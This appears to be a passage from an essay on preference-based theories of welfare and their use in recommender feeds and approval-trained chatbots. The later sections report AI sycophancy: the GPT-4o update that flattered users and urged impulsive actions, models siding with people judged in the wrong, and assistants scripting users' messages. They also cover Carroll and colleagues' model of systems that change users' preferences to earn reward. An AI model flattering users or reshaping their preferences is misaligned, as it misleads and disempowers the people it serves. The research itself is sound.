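Many philosophers have tried to save the desire theory by replacing people's actual preferences with the ones they would have under better conditions. Railton gave an influential version in 1986. He imagines an actual person, with her own character and circumstances, having full and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation and making no errors of reasoning. He holds that what is good for her is what this improved version of her would want her actual self to want.

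Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them would be good for him.

Railton has the informed self advise the actual self, instead of choosing for itself, because the two may benefit from different things. James Griffin remarked that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now would do him no favour. An adviser could take his untrained palate into account. But a well-informed adviser may not be kind. Heathwood imagines one who wishes his actual self ill because he finds him so ignorant and uncultivated. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but the definition would then be circular, because it would use the idea of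 what is good for someone to explain that same idea.

In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed self could exist. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would need to know what it is like to live each of them. Sobel considers an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are open to her. Her ignorance is part of what her life is like, so an adviser who knows the alternatives can't experience that life as she does. Even an adviser who lived each life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and remembered them all at the end would be looking back on each life from a point of view that belongs to none of them.

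Rosati adds that appreciating a life can require a particular character, and nobody could have every character at once. Someone who finds company exhausting cannot also experience it as a person who thrives on it does. Even if an adviser could combine all these points of view, it isn't clear why a shy person should accept the preferences of someone so unlike her.

None of this affects Lonnie, because he already wants to feel better and his adviser only has to know about dehydration, not what it is like to live every possible life. Railton's method works well when a person lacks a fact about how to get something she wants. It is much less clear what advice the student would get from it, because each career might change her character and therefore how she would judge that career.

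### Desires that a person endorses

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to stop wanting it. Frankfurt used these second-order desires to explain free will, and other philosophers have adapted the idea to welfare. They hold that a person's welfare depends on her desires, including those about her other desires, but not on any she would rather not have.

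This gives a sensible answer about the unwilling addict, and perhaps about the woman, since what she says in the morning suggests she would gladly stop wanting another episode late at night. But it doesn't help with Lonnie, who has no objection to his craving for milk.

In 1975 Gary Watson asked why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are just more desires. A man whose upbringing made him ashamed of being gay may wish he were not attracted to men. The method would discard the attraction and keep the shame. He might also wish he were not ashamed, but then we would need a reason to trust that wish over the shame. Heathwood objects that the method also leaves out people who live in the moment and never consider their own desires, although their lives are not all worthless.

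### Discarding suspect choices

Some economists try to correct the record of a person's choices without describing an ideal self. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel start with all the choices she makes or would make, and the conditions in which she makes them. Some of these conditions, such as where a cafeteria displays its cakes, are ancillary, meaning that they can affect her choice but a planner treats them as irrelevant to her welfare. Roughly, their rule ranks one option above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

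*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12. Others, who received the mug first and could then sell it back, valued it at \$7.12. Suppose one student would value the mug at \$3.12 when choosing and \$7.12 when selling. Either way, she would take the mug over \$2 and \$8 over the mug, so the rule ranks the mug above \$2 and below \$8. At \$5 her choice depends on whether she is choosing or selling, so the rule gives no ranking.

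Taken literally, the rule also cannot rank options for anyone who chooses randomly. The woman sometimes watches videos and sometimes sleeps, so the rule ranks neither above the other. With enough data, it could not rank any of a Boltzmann chooser's options.

Bernheim and Rangel let the planner discard suspect choices so that the rule can rank more options. A choice is suspect if something impaired the person's ability to take in information, think it through or act on her decision. If the planner discards the woman's bedtime choices, and she always locks the app when she decides in advance, the rule ranks sleep above videos.

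It is hard to decide which choices are suspect. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Their choices are consistent with hunger having distorted their judgement, but also with hunger having reminded them how much a hungry person enjoys a Mars bar.

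Other economists adjust the utilities they infer from people's answers. Han Bleichrodt and co-authors consider a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The patient's answers conflict with expected utility theory. The economists would estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily the patient weighs losses than gains. They would then remove both effects and use the corrected utilities to choose a treatment.

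Infante and colleagues argue that these methods treat each person as a rational agent inside a shell of human psychology. They see no reason to think that such an agent exists. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. To find out what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But there may be nothing that determines how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If so, he has no preference between cake and fruit and makes no mistake by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and Joe need not be making one either.

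This is the student's preferential gap again, with less at stake. It doesn't show that all corrections are misguided. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to overpay for identical energy.

A defender of purified preferences could also define them without the inner agent, as the preferences a person would have if we made her attitudes consistent by changing as little as possible. But there may be several equally small changes. The woman intends to be rested tomorrow, believes that watching videos will leave her tired, and intends to watch them. She would become consistent if she gave up the videos or if she stopped caring about being rested. Consistency alone gives no reason to favour either change, though her regret each morning is a reason to favour the first.

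This objection doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's original rule, which discards no choices, because the rule doesn't assume that anyone has hidden preferences. But it can't settle most of the cases that led economists to look for a correction.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a much more ambitious idealisation, coherent extrapolated volition, as the goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up closer together. It would then act on the wishes they would share under those conditions.

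Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B. Most cases would be harder. Yudkowsky worried that the AI could not predict which of many things a person would come to want, which he called spread, and that her extrapolated wishes would conflict, which he called muddle. A person might also find her extrapolated wishes too alien to understand. He wanted the AI to act only when many people's wishes agreed strongly and had little spread or muddle, and to require less agreement to prevent an action than to take one.

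These precautions partly answer Sobel and Rosati. If a person has no single informed self, her extrapolated wishes will diverge, and the AI should not act on them. But the AI might then do very little. Nobody has shown that different people's wishes would converge, and followers of rival religions might only find better arguments for their own side.

The extrapolation also changes people's desires and attachments, not just their beliefs. Making people more like those they wish to be gives authority to second-order desires, including those of a fanatic who wishes he felt less pity. Growing up closer together would give people different attachments, which is not the same as correcting a mistake. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to follow people's wishes about how it should be done, but the AI's designers would have to choose a method before they could find out what those wishes were.

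### Who decides what counts as an error

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that all such corrections depend on value judgements from outside the theory of preference. Someone has to use ideas about what it is to flourish or live authentically to decide what counts as full information and which conditions are ancillary, because a person's preferences do not determine either. Falling in love probably affects people's judgement at least as much as hunger does, but few economists would discard the choices people make when in love.

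Railton has a partial answer. Lonnie's dehydration is a fact, not an opinion about the good life, and it matters because Lonnie himself wants to feel better. But if we correct only factual errors, we must accept some odd results. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. He might know all about the alternatives and still prefer to count. Heathwood reports a suspicion that philosophers who expect information to change the man's mind are tacitly assuming that idealisation removes desires for things that are not good to get. Anyone who assumes this has abandoned the desire theory. A committed desire theorist can instead accept that counting grass is good for the man.

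Edelman and colleagues also object that these methods can only exclude distorted preferences. Discarding every preference that the women in Andhra Pradesh had adapted to their circumstances would not have produced a demand for clean water. Asking more questions might have, but there are infinitely many possible questions, and choosing among them already requires some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that it can require telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure.

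Corrections can still be legitimate, but whoever makes them should be open about the judgements involved. A designer who stops the woman's video app at midnight because she asked for this at breakfast has decided that her request counts for more than what she does at one in the morning. That may well be right, and the designer can explain the decision to her and let her reverse it.

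## What happens when recommendation feeds follow users' choices

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that a platform selects for each user, largely by predicting the user's engagement (what they will click on, watch or like). A company that treats engagement as a sign of what users want is relying on revealed preference, and it does so millions of times a day.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform that only wants to make its users happy, but can observe only what they do, can still make them worse off. Their argument doesn't depend on companies putting advertising revenue first, which people often blame for disappointing feeds. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been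 hoping the host would move the bowl away.

### Two systems sharing one user

In the model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of the user. Each item in the feed appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

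A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, gaining *v* − *W* from each. She is then ready to leave, but stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W* and gives her nothing:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

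System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does not if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman who stays up late gets 2 from each video while she is interested and 0 after that, and that the time each video takes is worth 1 to her. She stays interested for four videos on average and then watches one more than she wants. She gains 1 from each of the first four and loses 1 on the last, so her utility is 4 − 1 = 3. The table shows what happens if the company changes the feed.

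| Videos in the feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Videos watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1.25 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Very hard to stop watching | 9/10 | 3/4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes lengthen her sessions from five videos to seven. A company that measured only session length would consider all three equally successful, although one helps her and two make her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. An example of the second problem is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

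In the last row, she would watch 13 videos if she opened the app, and the nine unwanted ones would harm her more than the other four would benefit her. She knows this, so she stays away. If the company had made its videos gradually harder to stop watching, engagement would have climbed steadily and then fallen to zero. This may be why some of the heaviest users of an app suddenly delete their accounts.

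Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose *v* is 2 + *p*, with everything else as before. When *p* is 0, she watches four videos and her utility is 4. At 0.5, she watches five and her utility is 5. At 0.75, she watches seven and her utility is back to 4, and at 0.88, she watches more than eleven and her utility is close to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only at lower values of *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

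In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Someone who thinks the woman's enjoyment at one in the morning also counts would value the extra videos more highly. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that she can foresee how much she will get out of a session. If so, the app must be worth something to her overall, or she would not keep opening it. But someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep using an app that makes her life worse.

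### What people choose in advance

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an experiment to measure how far people's phone use departs from what they would choose in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. The participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

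A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but over 12 weeks they spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than participants without the tool, a 16% reduction. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits that restricted their use. On average, participants would give up \$4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who expected to be happy with their choices in the moment would have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts those choices.

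The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group \$2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the unpaid group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. App use is therefore partly a habit, so a company that treats today's engagement as a sign of what people want is partly measuring the effect of what it showed them last month.

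Participants predicted their own behavior fairly well. They correctly expected the payments to have a lasting effect, and those offered neither payments nor limits underestimated their future use by only about 4%. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users can foresee how a session will go, at least with respect to its length.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the effect of the time limits because each day's overuse also strengthens the habit. The figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The participants were also volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys had guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. The estimate rises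 when they reweight the sample to resemble the US population.

People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most felt their phone made their life better, while 19% felt it made their life worse.

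The brief also estimates the cost of overuse at \$4.62 per person over three weeks, or about \$20 billion a year for all American social media users. Other estimates put the value Americans get from a single platform, beyond anything they pay for it, at between \$50 billion and more than \$300 billion a year. These estimates are compatible because the minutes people would rather have avoided are usually the least valuable ones, and are often only slightly worse than what they would have done instead.

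These estimates still come from choices. The researchers give more weight to the limit someone sets the day before than to what she does when the time comes, much as Bernheim and Rangel's planner would discard the woman's bedtime choices. People kept their limits for weeks, which is a good reason to take the limits seriously, but a person may also plan too strictly and be right to relax in the evening.

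### A month without Facebook

A different test is to take the product away and ask people how they feel. Hunt Allcott and three other economists did this before the 2018 US midterm elections, in an experiment published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was \$100. Among those who would accept less than \$102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate.

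The people who left Facebook scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who stayed. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues point out that this is still 25 to 40% of the improvement from psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. A more recent experiment found a smaller effect, about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index, from an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram.

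So people demanded a substantial sum to give up Facebook, yet felt slightly better without it. Measuring Facebook's value by the payments alone would have missed this improvement. But people weren't necessarily mistaken to demand that much. They may use Facebook to follow the news or keep up with a cousin, and care about doing so even if it doesn't make them happier. The group that left did know less about current events afterwards. A hedonist would say that they gained from the month away, but a desire theorist would consider what else they had lost before agreeing.

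Self-reports of well-being have problems too. Participants knew whether they had left Facebook, and anyone who had heard that social media is bad for people might have expected to feel better. In the phone experiment, the payments raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The time limits reduced use by less and raised well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which could also be chance.

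### Leaving alone and leaving together

Paying a few scattered people to leave Facebook does not show what would happen if their friends left too. Suppose a student's friends all arrange their evenings on Instagram, and a world without Instagram has a value of 0 for her. Using it along with everyone else is worth −20 because she finds it tiring, and being the only one who doesn't use it is worth −70 because she misses out on the evenings. She would need a payment of 50 to quit on her own. By the usual measure, Instagram is worth 50 to her, although she would pay up to 20 for it not to exist.

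In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in experiments that gave college students who used TikTok or Instagram a financial incentive to answer honestly. Many wanted payment to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit, themselves included. Both platforms benefited students by the usual measure, which takes other people's use as given. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the total was negative. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

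The student in the example takes the better of her two options, with no mistake or failure of self-control, so no improved model of human error would correct the inference from her choice. The company cannot learn from her behaviour what she would most like, because she is never offered it.

This evidence comes from students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do. They also had to judge what life would be like if everyone around them quit, which few of them had experienced. And the method still measures preferences. Asking students about a better set of options brings it closer to measuring welfare, but a student could misjudge how much she would enjoy a campus without TikTok, just as she could misjudge TikTok.

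Overuse and social pressure can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues note that one person's excessive use may draw in her friends, whose own habits then keep them there. Their 31% estimate does not include this effect.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

People's choices affect both what a feed shows them and how long they spend on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They published their study plan in advance, then compared the tweets the algorithm selected with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

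The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them.

Engagement and approval can differ like this because an angry reply also counts as engagement. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing with a stranger has given the company a strong signal, but she may not want more such arguments. An advantage of the audit is that users answered questions about tweets rather than about social media in general. However, the result on their preferences covers only political tweets, so it doesn't show that they disliked the rest of the feed. People may also tell a researcher that they want calmer political content than they actually enjoy.

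### Ranking by something better

Milli and colleagues also examined the effect of ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it might also show people more of what they already agree with. Users may sincerely prefer that and still be worse informed. The researchers therefore recommend balancing stated preferences against engagement. Their results show which tweets would rank higher or lower, but not how people would feel after months of using such a feed.

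A more practical drawback of surveys is that companies get far fewer answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to work out when clicks are trustworthy. If changes that lengthen sessions also make users more satisfied, the company can keep using engagement for that kind of content. If satisfaction falls, it should rely on engagement less. A company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If the woman wanted to watch four videos and watched seven, the three unwanted ones imply a moreishness of 0.75 in the model.

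Trying to eliminate unwanted videos altogether would be a mistake. Someone who never opens the app watches none, and in the example where moreish videos were also more enjoyable, the woman was best off when she watched one video too many.

Another signal is whether people come back, since opening an app is more likely to be a considered decision than staying on it. Suppose the woman has a busier neighbour whose time is worth 1.2 per video. With the original feed, the neighbour's utility is 2. If the company makes its videos harder to stop watching, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.75, the neighbour's utility falls to −0.4 and she stops using the app. Average sessions among the remaining users rise from five videos to seven, but the two women together watch 30% less, a loss the company would miss if it looked only at session length.

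Delayed return is a better measure than time spent, but it still calls for caution because people also return out of habit or because of their friends. In the field evidence, the students who wished that TikTok did not exist were active users, so any count of returning visitors would have included them as satisfied.

Companies can also learn from how people respond to changes in design. If many users leave when the feed suggests a break, they had probably stopped enjoying it. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The number of suggestions on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of catching the woman's attention before she thinks, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. More thumbnails also make her likelier to find something good, so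 the best number is hard to judge. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, a company that maximises engagement tends to show too many, though they construct a case in which it shows too few.

Allcott and colleagues propose a test for whether a feature such as autoplay is addictive or merely engaging. It is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. The distinction now matters in court, where a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded \$6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues say that lawmakers and courts need more research on how to tell the two apart.

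Even a company that could tell them apart might not act on it. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, a count of daily active users in the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-meaning platform, which is useful for showing that good intentions are not enough. Real companies also have to want shorter sessions when those are better.

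The most direct approach is to let people state their own ideals and help them meet those ideals. A strict limit can stop people who have a good reason to continue, while a limit they can dismiss with a tap hardly restrains them. Allcott and colleagues are studying this trade-off with the phone experiment, in which some participants could extend a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. The delay is based on the idea that temptation fades quickly, so a decision about what to watch in a few minutes' time may be closer to what a person would choose in advance.

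Suppose the woman's app stopped at the point she had chosen at breakfast, but let her watch another episode after a two-minute wait. If she waited and pressed play, the company would have better evidence that she wanted the episode than it gets from autoplay.

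## Assistants trained on approval and preferences that change with use

Users can rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A thumbs-up seems to be better evidence of what a user wants than a long session on a video app, because she has stopped to judge the answer. But she usually does this before acting on it, and the answer may already have changed her mind.

### How approval becomes a reward

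Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, unlike the comparisons between answers that developers fit with a Bradley–Terry model. A developer can therefore train a model to predict the probability that an answer will get a thumbs-up, then train the language model using that probability as one of several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

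Suppose the woman who stays up late tells an assistant at one in the morning that she has had a hard week and deserves another episode. A frank reply reminds her how she felt this morning, and a flattering one agrees that she has earned it. In invented numbers, a signal for overall quality scores the frank reply 1 and the flattering one 0.4, while the predicted chances of a thumbs-up are 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the weight, the frank reply leads by

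$$0.6\,(1 - w) - 0.4\,w = 0.6 - w$$

so the flattering reply wins once approval has more than 60% of the weight. If approval starts at 40%, a change that adds 15 points leaves the frank reply ahead. Two such changes put the flattering reply in front, though a developer who tested them separately would have seen nothing wrong.

When the woman presses the button, she knows how the reply made her feel but not how tired she will be. She is also rating a judgment of her own conduct, and she never sees the franker reply she might have received.

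### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

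The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI thought the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

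This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no test that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The events before the launch are better evidence about approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

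OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Doing so would help with advice that people come to regret, but not with advice that changes what satisfies them.

### Experiments on flattery

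Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. Some of their cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they were, the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes a user who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

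For general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, since the chart labels each model with its difference from 39%. The figure excludes replies that took no explicit stand, leaving fewer than a third of the questions for a typical model.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version of the chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

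In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants who used the more agreeable chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, than participants who used the less agreeable version. Both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. If people cannot tell that a chatbot is flattering them, developers cannot expect them to give it lower ratings for doing so.

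The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery, because Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to feel guilty, and some of the gap in ratings from people disliking being condemned. The 9% gap is modest given these effects, although training can still exploit a small but consistent difference.

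It is also hard to say who was better off. In the imagined cases, the forum's verdict was some reason to think an apology was due, but nobody had ruled on the quarrels in the live experiment, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their intentions immediately after one conversation and did not follow up to see who apologised.

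### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site with a tool designed to protect users' privacy. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

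A transcript rarely shows what a user values or did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. The assistant supplied the exact words, emojis and instructions such as waiting three to four hours before sending, and the users appeared to send the messages as written. In other patterns, the assistant agreed with users who believed someone was persecuting them, or called a third party "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user cared about.

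Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 cases in every 100 million conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

Sharma and colleagues studied users' approval in conversations that people had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Their share of the rated conversations also rose, particularly after May 2025. The researchers do not know why. The mix of people who gave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

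The high ratings have several possible explanations too. Perhaps people enjoy flattery, but Sharma and colleagues allow that many may want to defer to someone else. Personal conversations might also earn more approval than technical ones for unrelated reasons, for instance because users notice at once when code fails. A separate test avoids that last problem by comparing different answers to the same invented prompt. In that test, a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

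None of this shows that the users were worse off. Someone whose partner really is abusive may benefit from hearing so plainly, and the study would still count the assistant's verdict as a risk. The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who returned to the conversation after sending a message the assistant had drafted. Some regretted sending it and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues did not measure how common such regret is among everyone who sent a drafted message, and most people have no reason to come back and report it.

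A developer could respond by asking users for their verdict a month later, which would catch the regretted messages. This would work less well for a user who came to believe, with the assistant's encouragement, that her neighbours were plotting against her, because by then she might be grateful to the assistant.

### When the earlier and the later self disagree

Micah Carroll and four co-authors study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Instead of one fixed reward function, their model gives a person a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines which reward function she currently has. An action *a* by the system can change both the state of the world *s* and the person:

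$$(s_t, \theta_t) \;\xrightarrow{\;a_t\;}\; (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

The same event can then be good under one of her reward functions and bad under another, and someone has to decide which function counts.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them, so the first showing has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each showing after that has a reward of +100. If the system stops, his original preferences return. Suppose that doing nothing has a reward of 0 and that the system has three turns.

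| Whose preferences evaluate all three turns | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each turn | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's total reward, judging each turn by his preferences at that turn, will convert him, because two turns of enthusiasm outweigh one of dislike. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on engagement over many steps come close to doing this. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible selves and cannot change back. If her average reward after changing would be higher than any average the system could achieve without changing her, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her.

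Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that maximises current reward and plans only one turn ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would choose clickbait for someone who enjoys it at first and then loses trust in the recommendations. Only a system that looks further ahead would take the lost trust into account.

Deferring to Bob's final preferences is even more dangerous. A single turn is enough to make changing his preferences worthwhile, because his earlier objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF for chatbots, where raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a high score by changing the rater's preferences, which would help explain why chatbots flatter users.

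Deferring to his initial preferences seems to give the right result only because he happened to start out sceptical. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his reward function, the system would keep showing him the material and draw him back in if he lost interest. Deferring to the initial self can also change a person. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, even though his reward would be −10 per turn by his new standards.

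The rewards and the effects of each action may not determine which of Bob's selves should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that our judgement can change when the story changes, even if the rewards and effects stay the same. Suppose they describe a boy learning piano. He hates his first lesson, comes to love playing, and would lose interest again if he stopped. Many people would side with the boy's later self, even if they were inclined to trust Bob's first self.

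Another weakness of the table's middle row is that it adds the earlier Bob's −100 to the later Bob's +100, which assumes that both selves measure reward on the same scale. Nobody could establish that from his choices, just as an observer couldn't tell whether the woman or her husband cares more about videos.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious is their own. It allows a policy π only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as doing nothing:

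$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\!\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

This rule protects Bob, because his sceptical self would veto the conspiracy theories, and it also rules out the piano lessons. It suits cases where all of a person's possible selves want much the same thing, but a teacher or therapist often has to go against what one of those selves wants.

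These examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system has perfect information about every reward function and about how its actions change people, which no real system has. Their result is harder to dismiss because the problem remains even under this assumption.

### Governing how preferences change

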